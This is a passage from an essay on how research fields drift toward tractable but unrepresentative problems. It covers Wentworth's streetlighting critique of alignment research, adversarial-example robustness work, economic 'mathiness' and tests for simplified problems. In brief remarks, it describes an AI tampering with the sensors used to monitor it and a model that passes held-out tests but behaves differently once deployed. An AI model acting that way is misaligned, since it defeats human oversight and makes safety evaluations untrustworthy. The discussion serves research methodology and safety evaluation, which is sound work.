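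Wentworth tells a similar story about companies. Sam, a hypothetical chief executive, wants to win the race to build very capable AI and needs a safety strategy. One adviser's view of the risks rules out racing, while another's can be stretched to allow it. Sam adopts the view that lets him race, and he may sincerely believe it. Even a hostile reviewer of Wentworth's post concedes that AI companies have incentives to believe alignment is easy.

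### Looking away

Wentworth doubts that newcomers face the hard problems squarely, though selection could fill a field with easy ones even if they did. His third character, Carol, is studying the same problem as Alice when she realizes that an AI might tamper with the sensors people use to watch it. In the extreme case nobody would notice that anything was wrong, so trial and error would stop working. She wonders whether people could manage without trusting the sensors at all, but sees nowhere to start and within seconds goes back to something easier.

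After choosing an easier version of the problem, Carol may justify it by saying that the problem is impossible without her simplifying assumption, that the easy version will help a little, or that future AIs will solve the rest. Wentworth thinks that most often she doesn't consider whether her work is useful, because the people around her treat it as useful.

Turner's account of why he kept proving theorems fits this description. Wentworth also mentions a workshop in which people tried to solve levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* in one attempt, and apparently kept adding assumptions the way Carol does. This is the closest he comes to offering an experiment, but he describes it in one sentence and gives no numbers. Players also know that every level has a solution, while Carol doesn't know whether her problem has one.

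Wentworth's theory is hard to test because he says that anyone who flinches will find a rationalization, and will find another when argued out of the first. A researcher's defence of her work then counts as evidence that she flinched. Wentworth says this is unfair to the people he describes and apologizes for it.

The replies contain first-hand impressions on both sides. One researcher thought that about 90% of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that seemed useful for the big problem, and added that people gain respect by pointing out new difficulties. Another person had heard researchers say that the real problems were too hard and that they had to eat and have friends. A third had met between 100 and 200 people in AI safety over two years and judged that the vast majority were doing comfortable things. These impressions could all be accurate, since the three know different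 people.

### Who enters the field

Wentworth mostly blames recruitment. He says that effective altruism student clubs have been the main route into alignment work, and that they attract fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates, who don't know enough to get started on the hard problems. He thinks getting started takes roughly the ability and knowledge of a "physics postdoc", though he has only an undergraduate degree himself. In his experience, physicists often see right away how to begin.

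This is the easiest of his claims to check, and it has held up worst. One reply gave figures for MATS, a training programme he mentions as a typical first step. Undergraduates made up about 20% of its participants over roughly four rounds, and about half of those it accepted were working professionals. In the latest round, personal recommendations brought in the most applicants, followed by posts on X and online courses, and student groups came sixth. The hostile review, which scored the post −4, also lists the technical background of MATS participants among the facts he got wrong.

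The figures show only how applicants to one programme heard of it. A professional who applied after seeing a post on X might have first learned about the subject in a student club years earlier. But Wentworth gave no figures, so for now the evidence is against him. His selection model doesn't depend on this claim, since a physicist with nothing to show after two years can also lose her grant.

### What reviewers can see

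Image researchers also favoured a convenient problem, and most of them needed to please conference reviewers more than safety funders. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) recount in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* that when Lipton was a new doctoral student, an experienced colleague told him his paper needed more equations. The colleague didn't approve of this, but knew that equations tend to convince reviewers that a paper is deep, even when they are hard to follow.

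One result is the *spurious theorem*, which makes a paper look authoritative without supporting its main claim. Lipton and Steinhardt's best example comes from the paper that introduced Adam, a popular method for training neural networks. Its theorem covers only convex problems, in which the error forms a single bowl. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem, so the theorem didn't apply to the paper's main use for Adam. The proof also later turned out to be wrong. Adam had performed well in experiments all along, so the theorem had mostly served to make the paper look rigorous. Steinhardt admits he did the same with a discussion of "staged strong Doeblin chains" that had little to do with his algorithm.

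Scores have a similar appeal, because a reviewer can compare a new number with an old one without thinking about what either is for. According to Lipton and Steinhardt, reviewers may also feel obliged to accept a flawed paper with strong results, since rejecting it doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix the flaws before the next conference. The field's rapid growth makes this worse, because new reviewers are easier to impress with a theorem and overworked ones fall back on a checklist.

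Their paper cites two studies that measured the effect. Melis and colleagues found that better tuning explained a series of improvements that researchers had credited to new network designs. With equal tuning, a design that had hardly changed since 1997 performed best. In 2009 Armstrong and colleagues noticed that papers on search engines and similar systems kept beating the same weak baselines, so a long run of reported improvements added up to no meaningful gain. In both cases researchers published steady gains without making much progress even on the formal problem. These studies are good evidence that scores can reward the wrong work, but they don't show what the researchers would otherwise have chosen to study.

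Researchers can also start using the original problem's name for its formalization. "Reading comprehension" was once a grand challenge for AI, but by 2018 it meant predicting answers accurately on particular datasets. Chen, Bolton and Manning examined one of these datasets, built from news stories, and found that a single sentence was enough to answer 73% of the questions and that only 2% required several. Anyone who heard only that machines were getting better at reading comprehension would not have known that the problem had changed. Researchers caused the same confusion by using "adversarial example" and "unlearning" for problems with different definitions.

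The format of a conference paper makes such substitutions hard to challenge. Lipton and Steinhardt wrote that a typical paper takes a problem, usually an established one, offers an algorithm or analysis, and reports experiments. Neither algorithms nor experiments can settle whether the problem was worth solving. They wanted conferences to make room for critical essays, and acknowledged their own stake in that proposal.

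The small-perturbation problem suited this system unusually well. The forum post *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?* suggests that the problem caught on because it fits into one short equation and needs no domain knowledge. Someone who attacks a malware detector, by contrast, has to know which parts of a program can change without breaking it. The post also suggests that the papers were fun to read. A change too small to see makes a powerful machine give an absurd answer, which is funny and flatters people who can still recognize the picture.

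The author offers these ideas as speculation, the same word Lipton and Steinhardt use for their account of causes. The low barrier to entry is the best supported of them, since it explains how a field could produce thousands of papers on one problem while few people collected data on real attackers.

### The same complaint in economics

Lipton and Steinhardt use *mathiness* to mean mathematics that impresses without explaining. They took the word from the economist Romer, whose *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (2015) applies it to writing that mixes words and symbols but leaves the links between them loose. His model of good practice is Robert Solow's theory of growth. Solow made a bridging argument by tying the word "capital" to a variable in his equations, and the variable to national accounts and observable machines. A later paper introduced an input called "location" and assumed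 that a country's supply of it grows with its population. Romer asks whether a 70-year-old retiree adds as much location as a five-year-old. The input had no unit and referred to nothing observable.

In his most instructive example, the convenient step is a choice between two calculations. Lucas and Moll had a model in which growth settles at a steady rate γ, but only under an assumption about people's initial knowledge that was hard to justify. They offered a more plausible version, in which initial knowledge is limited and new knowledge arrives at a very low rate β, and they argued that observers couldn't tell the two apart. If g is the growth rate at date T, the result depends on which limit comes first:

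lim β→0 ( lim T→∞ g ) = γ

lim T→∞ ( lim β→0 g ) = 0

Suppose new knowledge arrives once in 10,000 years on average. Anyone who waits long enough will see growth of γ, as in the first line. But someone who measures growth after a century has about a 99% chance of finding that the knowledge hasn't arrived and growth is close to zero. Every measurement happens at some date, so observers could easily tell the two versions apart. Romer and others told Lucas and Moll about this, but a leading journal still published the claim.

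Romer fears that mathematical economics could fail the way a used-car market does when buyers can't spot the bad cars. Readers who have wasted time on empty mathematics stop checking any of it. Careful authors then gain nothing from their care, so they stop being careful. He cites a published proof by Lucas as a sign that this has begun. The proof needs α/γ to be less than 1, but the same page gives γ = αγ/(γ + δ), which means α = γ + δ and so α/γ is greater than 1. Romer considers this an honest slip, but no colleague, reviewer or editor caught it.

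One missed error is weak evidence about a whole discipline, and Romer is not neutral, because he developed the main rival to the theory that his targets defend. He also blames a different motive from that of Lipton's colleague, who was trying to get a paper past reviewers. Romer's targets were economists defending a position, and in a blog post about the paper he presents their loose mathematics as a symptom of factions that would rather keep their identities than settle a question. He wants to protect the genuine theory that it imitates. In both cases, though, readers gave credit for mathematics without checking what it was connected to.

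### Perhaps the easy problems are the right ones

According to the review that scored Wentworth's post −4, much of what he calls streetlighting is "correct prioritization by tractability". Suppose solving an easy problem is worth 1 and solving a hard one is worth 50. If a year's work raises the chance of solving the easy problem by 20 percentage points and the hard one by 0.1, the expected gain is 0.2 for the easy problem and 0.05 for the hard one. A researcher who cares only about results should then choose the easy problem, and an outside observer couldn't tell her apart from Bob.

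The drunk is foolish because he knows he lost his keys in the park. If he had no idea where they were, it would make sense to start where he could see. Alignment researchers know less about where to look than the joke implies. A critical comment on the post observed that the lists of "core" problems Wentworth recommends all differ, and that Paul Christiano once listed 27 disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky's list. Most of these views must therefore be wrong somewhere, and a researcher who sticks to the hard problem may spend years on one that doesn't matter. The commenter guessed that such persistence had harmed the field about as much as streetlighting.

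Leo Gao, another critic, replied that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, and that a few people do good work anyway. A defender of the post answered that the trouble in alignment is that the poor work spreads best, but agreed that interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long. Another of Wentworth's allies thought that the field of 2024 would eventually solve the real problems by working on one tractable problem after another, though it would take a very long time. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much time is left, since someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years can call a research programme a distraction even if it would succeed in fifty.

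Incentives and good judgement both lead researchers to tractable problems, so the popularity of those problems doesn't show which is responsible. Better evidence comes from how researchers respond when someone shows that a problem no longer helps with the real one it was meant to address. Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders after poor results in its own tests, as researchers using good judgement would. Most image researchers kept to small perturbations for years after Gilmer and colleagues questioned that restriction, which looks more like a response to incentives to publish and improve scores. However, some of them may have disagreed with the criticism, and it didn't apply to everyone.

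Most of the evidence on motives is testimony. Of the proposed causes, Wentworth's selection model would be the simplest to test. A funder could sort old applications by how hard the proposed problem was, then check who got a second grant and what they had produced with the first. If people working on hard problems left faster, and their lower output explained most of the difference, he would be right about the mechanism. The test wouldn't show whether the people who left had been working on the right problems.

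### Whose work is the distraction?

People who agree that the field is distracted disagree about what is distracting it. Wentworth mostly blames work on today's models, and his preferred remedy is to recruit physicists and let them form a largely separate community. One reply took almost the opposite view, calling the theoretical work "a castle in the clouds" and saying that the field's biggest mistake was waiting so long to experiment on real systems. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, had made a similar case about machine learning in 2017, when he pointed out that the telescope came before optical theory and the steam engine before thermodynamics.

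The hostile reviewer thought about 80% of Wentworth's post was a man who likes physics complaining about other people's taste. A more favourable reviewer gave the post +4 and praised its account of flinching, but doubted that researchers must aim at one big problem, since good researchers can get far by following their curiosity.

Another critic, who had helped organize the theory conference that Wentworth held up as a model, believed that theory was neglected and possibly crucial but found blanket dismissals of mainstream work silly. His first example of exciting mainstream work was sparse autoencoders, and DeepMind reported negative results on them within months. Wentworth could fairly count those results in his favour, although they came from experiments, not theory.

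Even close allies disagree about which research addresses the real problem. Nate Soares of MIRI, whose critique of other people's plans Wentworth recommends, worries that an AI's abilities may suddenly extend to many new areas while its good behaviour does not. He thinks most plans avoid this problem or assume it away, including work on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem that Alice rightly found hard. Soares presents his criticisms as conversations with imaginary versions of the researchers, and warns that he has probably misunderstood some of them. He credits Wentworth's own research with attacking the real difficulty, although the imaginary Wentworth admits that he is mostly working on something else.

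## When is a simplified problem worth working on?

Even when researchers can't agree on which problems are real, they still have to decide whether a simplified problem deserves their time. The usual argument for working on one is that anyone who can't solve the simple problem can't solve the hard one either. Carlini and colleagues defend work on norm-bounded robustness this way, but they grant that success on small changes doesn't imply success against realistic attacks.

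### When the argument holds

The argument works only if every solution to the target problem would also solve the simplified one. A single system that solves the target and fails the simplified test is enough to refute it. For small changes to images, this means that three things have to be true:

- No change within the budget alters the picture's true label.
- A real attacker could make every change that the budget allows.
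- A wrong label from the classifier does the damage that people are worried about.

The standard CIFAR-10 problem fails the first condition, since Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that its attacks invalidate the label on about one picture in ten. This limits accuracy to about 90%, which matters little for a model that scores 45% but a lot for one that scores 85%. Bartoldson and colleagues also cite Gaziv and colleagues' finding that attacks built against a robust network fool people more easily, so the condition gets harder to meet as defences improve. One remedy is to count only pictures that still show the original object, but then somebody has to look at them, which the distance limit was meant to avoid.

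Whether an attacker could make the changes depends on the case. Kang and colleagues mention advertisers who alter the pixels of their adverts to get past ad blockers. These advertisers supply the image file, so they can set every pixel. Someone who puts stickers on a road sign has much less control, because the distance, the light and the camera also affect the pixels. Carlini and colleagues note that papers often assume direct control of the input without saying so.

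The standard problem also gives the attacker full knowledge of the model. Carlini and colleagues justify this with Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. They allow a defender to keep a secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. An encryption key meets both requirements, but the weights of a large network are expensive to replace, so it is prudent to assume the attacker knows them. This assumption isn't always necessary, since a company whose weights never leak might be safe with a model that fails the test.

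The third condition is the easiest to overlook. Gilmer and colleagues discuss the suggestion that drivers might alter their number plates so that traffic cameras misread them. A misreading would only guarantee that a clerk looked at the photograph, so the driver would gain nothing. The camera and the clerk together can solve the target problem even if tiny changes to the plate fool the camera's classifier. Similarly, a social media site might ban an account the first time it uploads a forbidden picture, which would stop attacks that need many attempts. Carlini and colleagues' argument is about classifiers, but the people who need protection care whether the whole system works.

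Even when all three conditions hold, the argument applies only to complete solutions. Researchers usually have partial ones, and partly meeting a necessary condition may not bring them any closer to the target. In Kang and colleagues' tests, for example, larger training budgets eventually made networks less robust to other attacks while the L-infinity score was still rising.

### Why a necessary step can still wait

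A hard problem has many necessary conditions, so the fact that a condition is necessary isn't enough reason to start with it. A secure digit classifier, for instance, also has to cope with a line drawn across the picture, which easily fooled the Mądry defence. To find out whether a defence is any good, it makes sense to start with conditions that are easy to test and that most defences fail. Small perturbations were a good choice in 2014, when they were easy to try and fooled every model, but they became a worse one once a point of progress required hundreds of millions of artificial pictures.

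Work on something else can also complete a step, so that it needs no separate work. Gilmer and colleagues studied an artificial dataset for which they could prove how robustness depends on ordinary accuracy. An attacker could reliably find mistakes even when the model got fewer than one in a hundred million random inputs wrong. The networks were already close to the best L2 robustness possible at their error rate, so the only way to make them much more robust was to reduce ordinary errors. Trying to improve robustness directly would have meant working on the wrong quantity. Nobody has shown such a tight connection for photographs, but the example shows that the obvious order of work can be backwards.

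### Explaining a mechanism and certifying a system

Unrealistic problems can still be useful. Every scientific model leaves things out, and the philosopher William Wimsatt's *False Models as Means to Truer Theories* lists twelve uses for false models. For example, they can be a starting point for better models, reveal an effect too small to see otherwise, or show which assumptions a result depends on. Wimsatt's most important requirement for a useful false model is that researchers can trace its failures to particular assumptions and replace those assumptions.

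His main example is the early mapping of fruit-fly genes. Paired chromosomes sometimes swap segments, and a swap is more likely to separate two genes that are far apart. Suppose genes A, B and C lie in a row, with a 10% chance of a swap between A and B and a 10% chance between B and C. If swaps are independent, both should happen 1% of the time. In 1913 the geneticist Sturtevant looked for such double swaps between genes that were close together and found none. He concluded that one swap prevents another nearby. J. B. S. Haldane later described the independent model as assuming an "infinitely flexible chromosome", which suggests that the model fails because real chromosomes are too stiff to twist tightly enough to cross over twice in a short distance. The simple model's failure led researchers to a real mechanism.

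A model with false assumptions can still explain something if people know which assumptions are false. Goodfellow and colleagues treated neural networks as roughly linear to explain why many tiny changes to an input add up to a large change in the output. Networks aren't linear, but the explanation predicted that a fast attack would work, and it did. Similarly, anyone can change the human's error rate in the off-switch game and see when the robot stops deferring to her.

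Certifying a system is a different job. People who may never read the proof rely on the certificate, and one false assumption can make it worthless without anyone noticing. One example is the certified MNIST defence that kept its old answer after the digit had changed. Rando and colleagues suggest that papers declare whether they are about security or scientific understanding. Readers would then know which of these jobs a model is supposed to do.

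Wimsatt thinks that whether a model fits well enough depends on what it is for. He warns that people apply a model to new cases because it worked in an old one. He also describes a bias in how researchers repair models. When a model of an organism fails because it oversimplifies the organism's surroundings, biologists tend to add detail about the organism's insides rather than its surroundings. Image researchers seem to have done the same. They improved the networks, the training data and the search for attacks, but for years most of them did not change their description of the attacker.

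### Five tests and how to game them

Researchers can check a simplified problem before spending a decade on it. The easiest check is to write down the bridging argument at the start, including which assumptions are there only for convenience. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*. They ask whether an AI can help people defend themselves without also helping attackers, when it can't tell who is asking. In their model, a defender and an attacker play a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and both can read the AI's advice. Once a player knows the defender's best strategy, they can work out the attacker's just by solving linear equations. So if the AI always tells the defender enough to play perfectly, a capable attacker can always play perfectly too.

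Mattsson and colleagues explain that they chose such games because they give "helpful" and "harmful" exact meanings, not because most real conflicts are like that. They also spend several pages on whether the model suits the problem, noting for instance that it gives the AI unlimited computing power and leaves out conversations in which the AI could learn who it is talking to. They admit that a developer can't work out from the theorem how much helpfulness to give up. A discussion like this takes a few days to write. Researchers can easily fake it by adding a paragraph of limitations without changing the claims in the abstract, so reviewers should check whether the claims got narrower.

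*Relaxing an assumption* takes more work. Mattsson and colleagues replaced their limit on the players' computing power with a limit on what the players know. One of the new games has four equally likely situations. The defender wins in two of them if she knows which one she is in, and the attacker wins in the other two if he knows. If the AI publishes everything or nothing, each side wins half the time. If it identifies the situation only when that helps the defender, she wins three-quarters of the time, although the attacker reads the same advice. So the conflict between helping and not harming depends partly on whether the players lack computing power or knowledge. In a different game, where both sides hunt for the same treasure, public advice doesn't help the defender.

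The ecologist Richard Levins recommended building several models with different false assumptions and trusting the results that hold in all of them. Wimsatt quotes his slogan, "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies." The assumptions must be independent because ten models that share a false one will all reproduce its consequences. This test may take weeks for a small theorem and many new training runs for a trained system. Researchers can game it by relaxing an assumption they already know to be harmless, so it is better to let a critic choose which one to relax.

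*Holding out a threat* means testing a method against something its designers didn't prepare for. Kang and colleagues had to train dozens of networks to set up their test, but anyone scoring a new defence needs only six runs per attack, one at each strength, and no adversarial training. Skipping some of the runs would be risky, because one network trained against L2 changes looked robust when the picture was warped slightly but failed under stronger warping.

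Kang and colleagues ask people not to train on their six held-out attacks, but they can't enforce this, and a published attack is no longer a surprise. New attacks on language models shouldn't be hard to find. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) audits 932 papers on such attacks and finds that the rarer kinds get little study. It argues that the true gap is probably wider than its figures suggest, because its database may over-represent popular topics. But some attacks may be rare because no criminal would bother with them, so a held-out threat needs a bridging argument too.

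*Comparing with a simple baseline on a real task* exposed the weakness of sparse autoencoders. Attacks need baselines too. Gilmer and colleagues collected pictures that people had used to fool *Not Hotdog*, a phone app that says whether a photograph shows a hot dog. The pictures included a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume, and apparently nobody needed expertise in machine learning. If methods this simple work, a paper that presents a gradient-based attack as a practical threat should explain why anyone would prefer it. A fair comparison takes a lot of work because the baseline deserves as much tuning as the new method. Leaving the baseline untuned is the easiest way to cheat, so someone who expects it to win should do the tuning.

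The last test is to *set a condition for stopping* before the work begins. Suppose a team had promised in 2017 to give up on small perturbations unless training against them also helped against other attacks. It could have continued, because Kang and colleagues found that such training tripled the average score on six other attacks. If the team had instead promised to stop unless robust models also coped unusually well with new photographs, it would have had to stop, because Taori and colleagues found a near-zero correlation between the two. A team that wants to carry on can pick whichever condition it expects to meet. Funders could prevent this by agreeing the condition with someone who has no stake in the project.

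Stopping too early is also a danger. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) points out that adversarial training, the most successful defence, revived an idea that researchers had already tried and wrongly dismissed. A strict stopping rule would have prevented that revival. Researchers who set a stopping condition should therefore also state what new result would justify starting again.

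### Alignment as generalization

Machine learning researchers already test models on examples held out from the training data. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) propose holding out goals in the same way, and they develop a mathematical theory of this idea.

They start from the fact that nobody can write down "drive safely and comfortably" as a formula. A developer might train a car to imitate human drivers, but people roll through stop signs. A model can also improve its average score by predicting routine driving a little better while getting worse at rare hazards. Developers therefore write many narrower requirements. In the theory, each requirement is a proxy with three parts: a loss ℓ that measures how badly the system does, a distribution D of situations in which to measure it, and a threshold τ for the worst acceptable average. If 𝒯 is the whole population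 of requirements, the aim is to find a system h that makes this probability small:

Pr over (ℓ, D, τ) from 𝒯 of [ average of ℓ(h, x) over x from D > τ ]

This is the chance that the system fails a requirement picked at random. Once the car imitates people well enough to meet the threshold, imitating them better earns no more credit and can't make up for hitting a pedestrian. Image leaderboards have no such threshold, so every extra point counts as progress.

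The developer trains on some requirements and holds back others. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove how many held-back requirements are enough for a simple pass-or-fail check. Suppose losses run from 0 to 1, and we want to catch any system that misses more than a share ε of requirements by more than a margin γ. If we accept a system only when it passes every check, then to keep the chance of accepting a bad one below δ, it is enough to use

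n = 2 ln(1/δ) / ε requirements, with k = ln 2 / (2γ²) examples of each

With ε and δ at 5% and γ at 0.1, that means 120 new requirements with 35 examples each, or 4,200 examples in all, which is manageable. Measuring how far success on the training requirements overstates success in general takes many more. Their simplest method estimates that gap from the average squared size of the violations, and needs about 14,000 new requirements and 560,000 examples to get within 0.05 with 95% confidence. With a more sophisticated method, the number of examples grows more slowly as the estimate gets more precise. But they also prove that, in the worst case, halving the error always takes about four times as many requirements.

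By the same reasoning, passing a short list of held-out threats establishes little. Suppose Kang and colleagues' six attacks were drawn at random from all possible attacks, and a defence passed all six with no measurement error. We could then conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the defence fails against at most about 39% of attacks. Even this weak conclusion doesn't follow for the actual six, because the researchers didn't draw them at random but wanted attacks that were fast and worked with gradients.

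The main difficulty with the theory is that it assumes someone can draw requirements independently from a population that faithfully represents what people want. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say they haven't solved this. They suggest that an AI could write the requirements, but warn that it might share blind spots with the system it is testing. A thousand near-copies of one requirement would look like thorough testing but leave everything else untested.

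The guarantee also requires the developer to finish the system before the test. If she looks at the failures, fixes them and tests again on the same requirements, the guarantee's numbers are no longer valid. She needs either new requirements for each test or a more complicated analysis, and under commercial pressure she may be tempted to skip both. The certificate also covers only situations like those in the test. A model that can distinguish a test from real use could pass all 120 requirements and then behave differently in real use.

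The theory doesn't yet explain when training on some requirements leads to success on others. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua offer a training method that repeatedly gives more weight to the requirements a system is failing. It provably satisfies the training requirements if some system can meet all of them with room to spare and if the learning algorithm is reliably good under every weighting. This guarantee doesn't cover the held-back requirements. The proposal is therefore a way to check a solution to the alignment problem, not to find one. It is useful in practice because it makes people ask where their requirements came from and how many they held back.

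### Have rules changed what researchers do?

Useful tests won't help if researchers ignore them. Adversarial machine learning offers some evidence here, because its leading critics have spent years telling people how to evaluate defences. In their slides *Advice on performing adversarial example defense evaluations* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner listed a precise threat model as the first of three requirements. In the paper behind the slides, Athalye and colleagues wrote that every defence proposal must attempt an adaptive attack. They compared this to a final check on test data, which researchers should run only after the design is complete.

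Researchers listened, and between 2017 and 2020 adaptive attacks went from rare to almost universal in defence papers. *Adversarial robustness via stochastic regularization of neural activation sensitivity* (2020), which itself proposes a defence, calls evaluation against such attacks "a mandatory step" before publication. The shift is unusually clear evidence that a research norm can spread quickly.

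The quality of the tests improved much less. All thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 came with a published evaluation of their robustness. Four years later, the re-evaluation of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence again found only slight robustness, using existing techniques, and still attributed the problem with defence evaluations mainly to method. It adds that attacks need testing too, and describes a bug that let the changes to an image grow by another 8/255 at each stage of an attack, so that after three stages they could reach three times the limit.

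Requiring researchers to share their code may do more good than requiring them to test their own defences. Tramèr and colleagues got the source code for all thirteen defences, either publicly or on request, and used it to look for weaknesses that the papers didn't mention. Designers hope their defence will survive, which gives them a reason to go easy on it that outsiders don't have.

In research on language models and security, good practice still depends heavily on someone having written a rule for it. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) checked papers in that area for nine common pitfalls. Five of them, including leaked test data and results that change with the wording of a prompt, appeared in more than 20% of the papers. The papers discussed only 15.71% of the pitfalls they contained. None of the papers discussed model ambiguity, which means failing to specify exactly which model the researchers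 used, although one sentence would usually prevent it.

There is much less evidence that rules have changed which problems people choose. A threat model such as "L-infinity, 8/255, full knowledge of the network" can be precise without being realistic. The usual rules even partly protect the simplified problem. Carlini and colleagues say that an attack outside a defence's stated limits is useful research but doesn't count as breaking the defence. That is fair to the defenders, who never claimed to stop such attacks, but it also means a defence can keep its place on a leaderboard however easily a real attacker would get round it.

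In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues wrote that anyone who studies a set of rules for security reasons should name at least one real system that fits those rules. A conference could test this requirement by asking a random half of its authors to name such a system and explain how their result would help protect it. If the requirement has any effect, those authors should make narrower security claims than the other half, and more of them should be working on different problems by the next conference.
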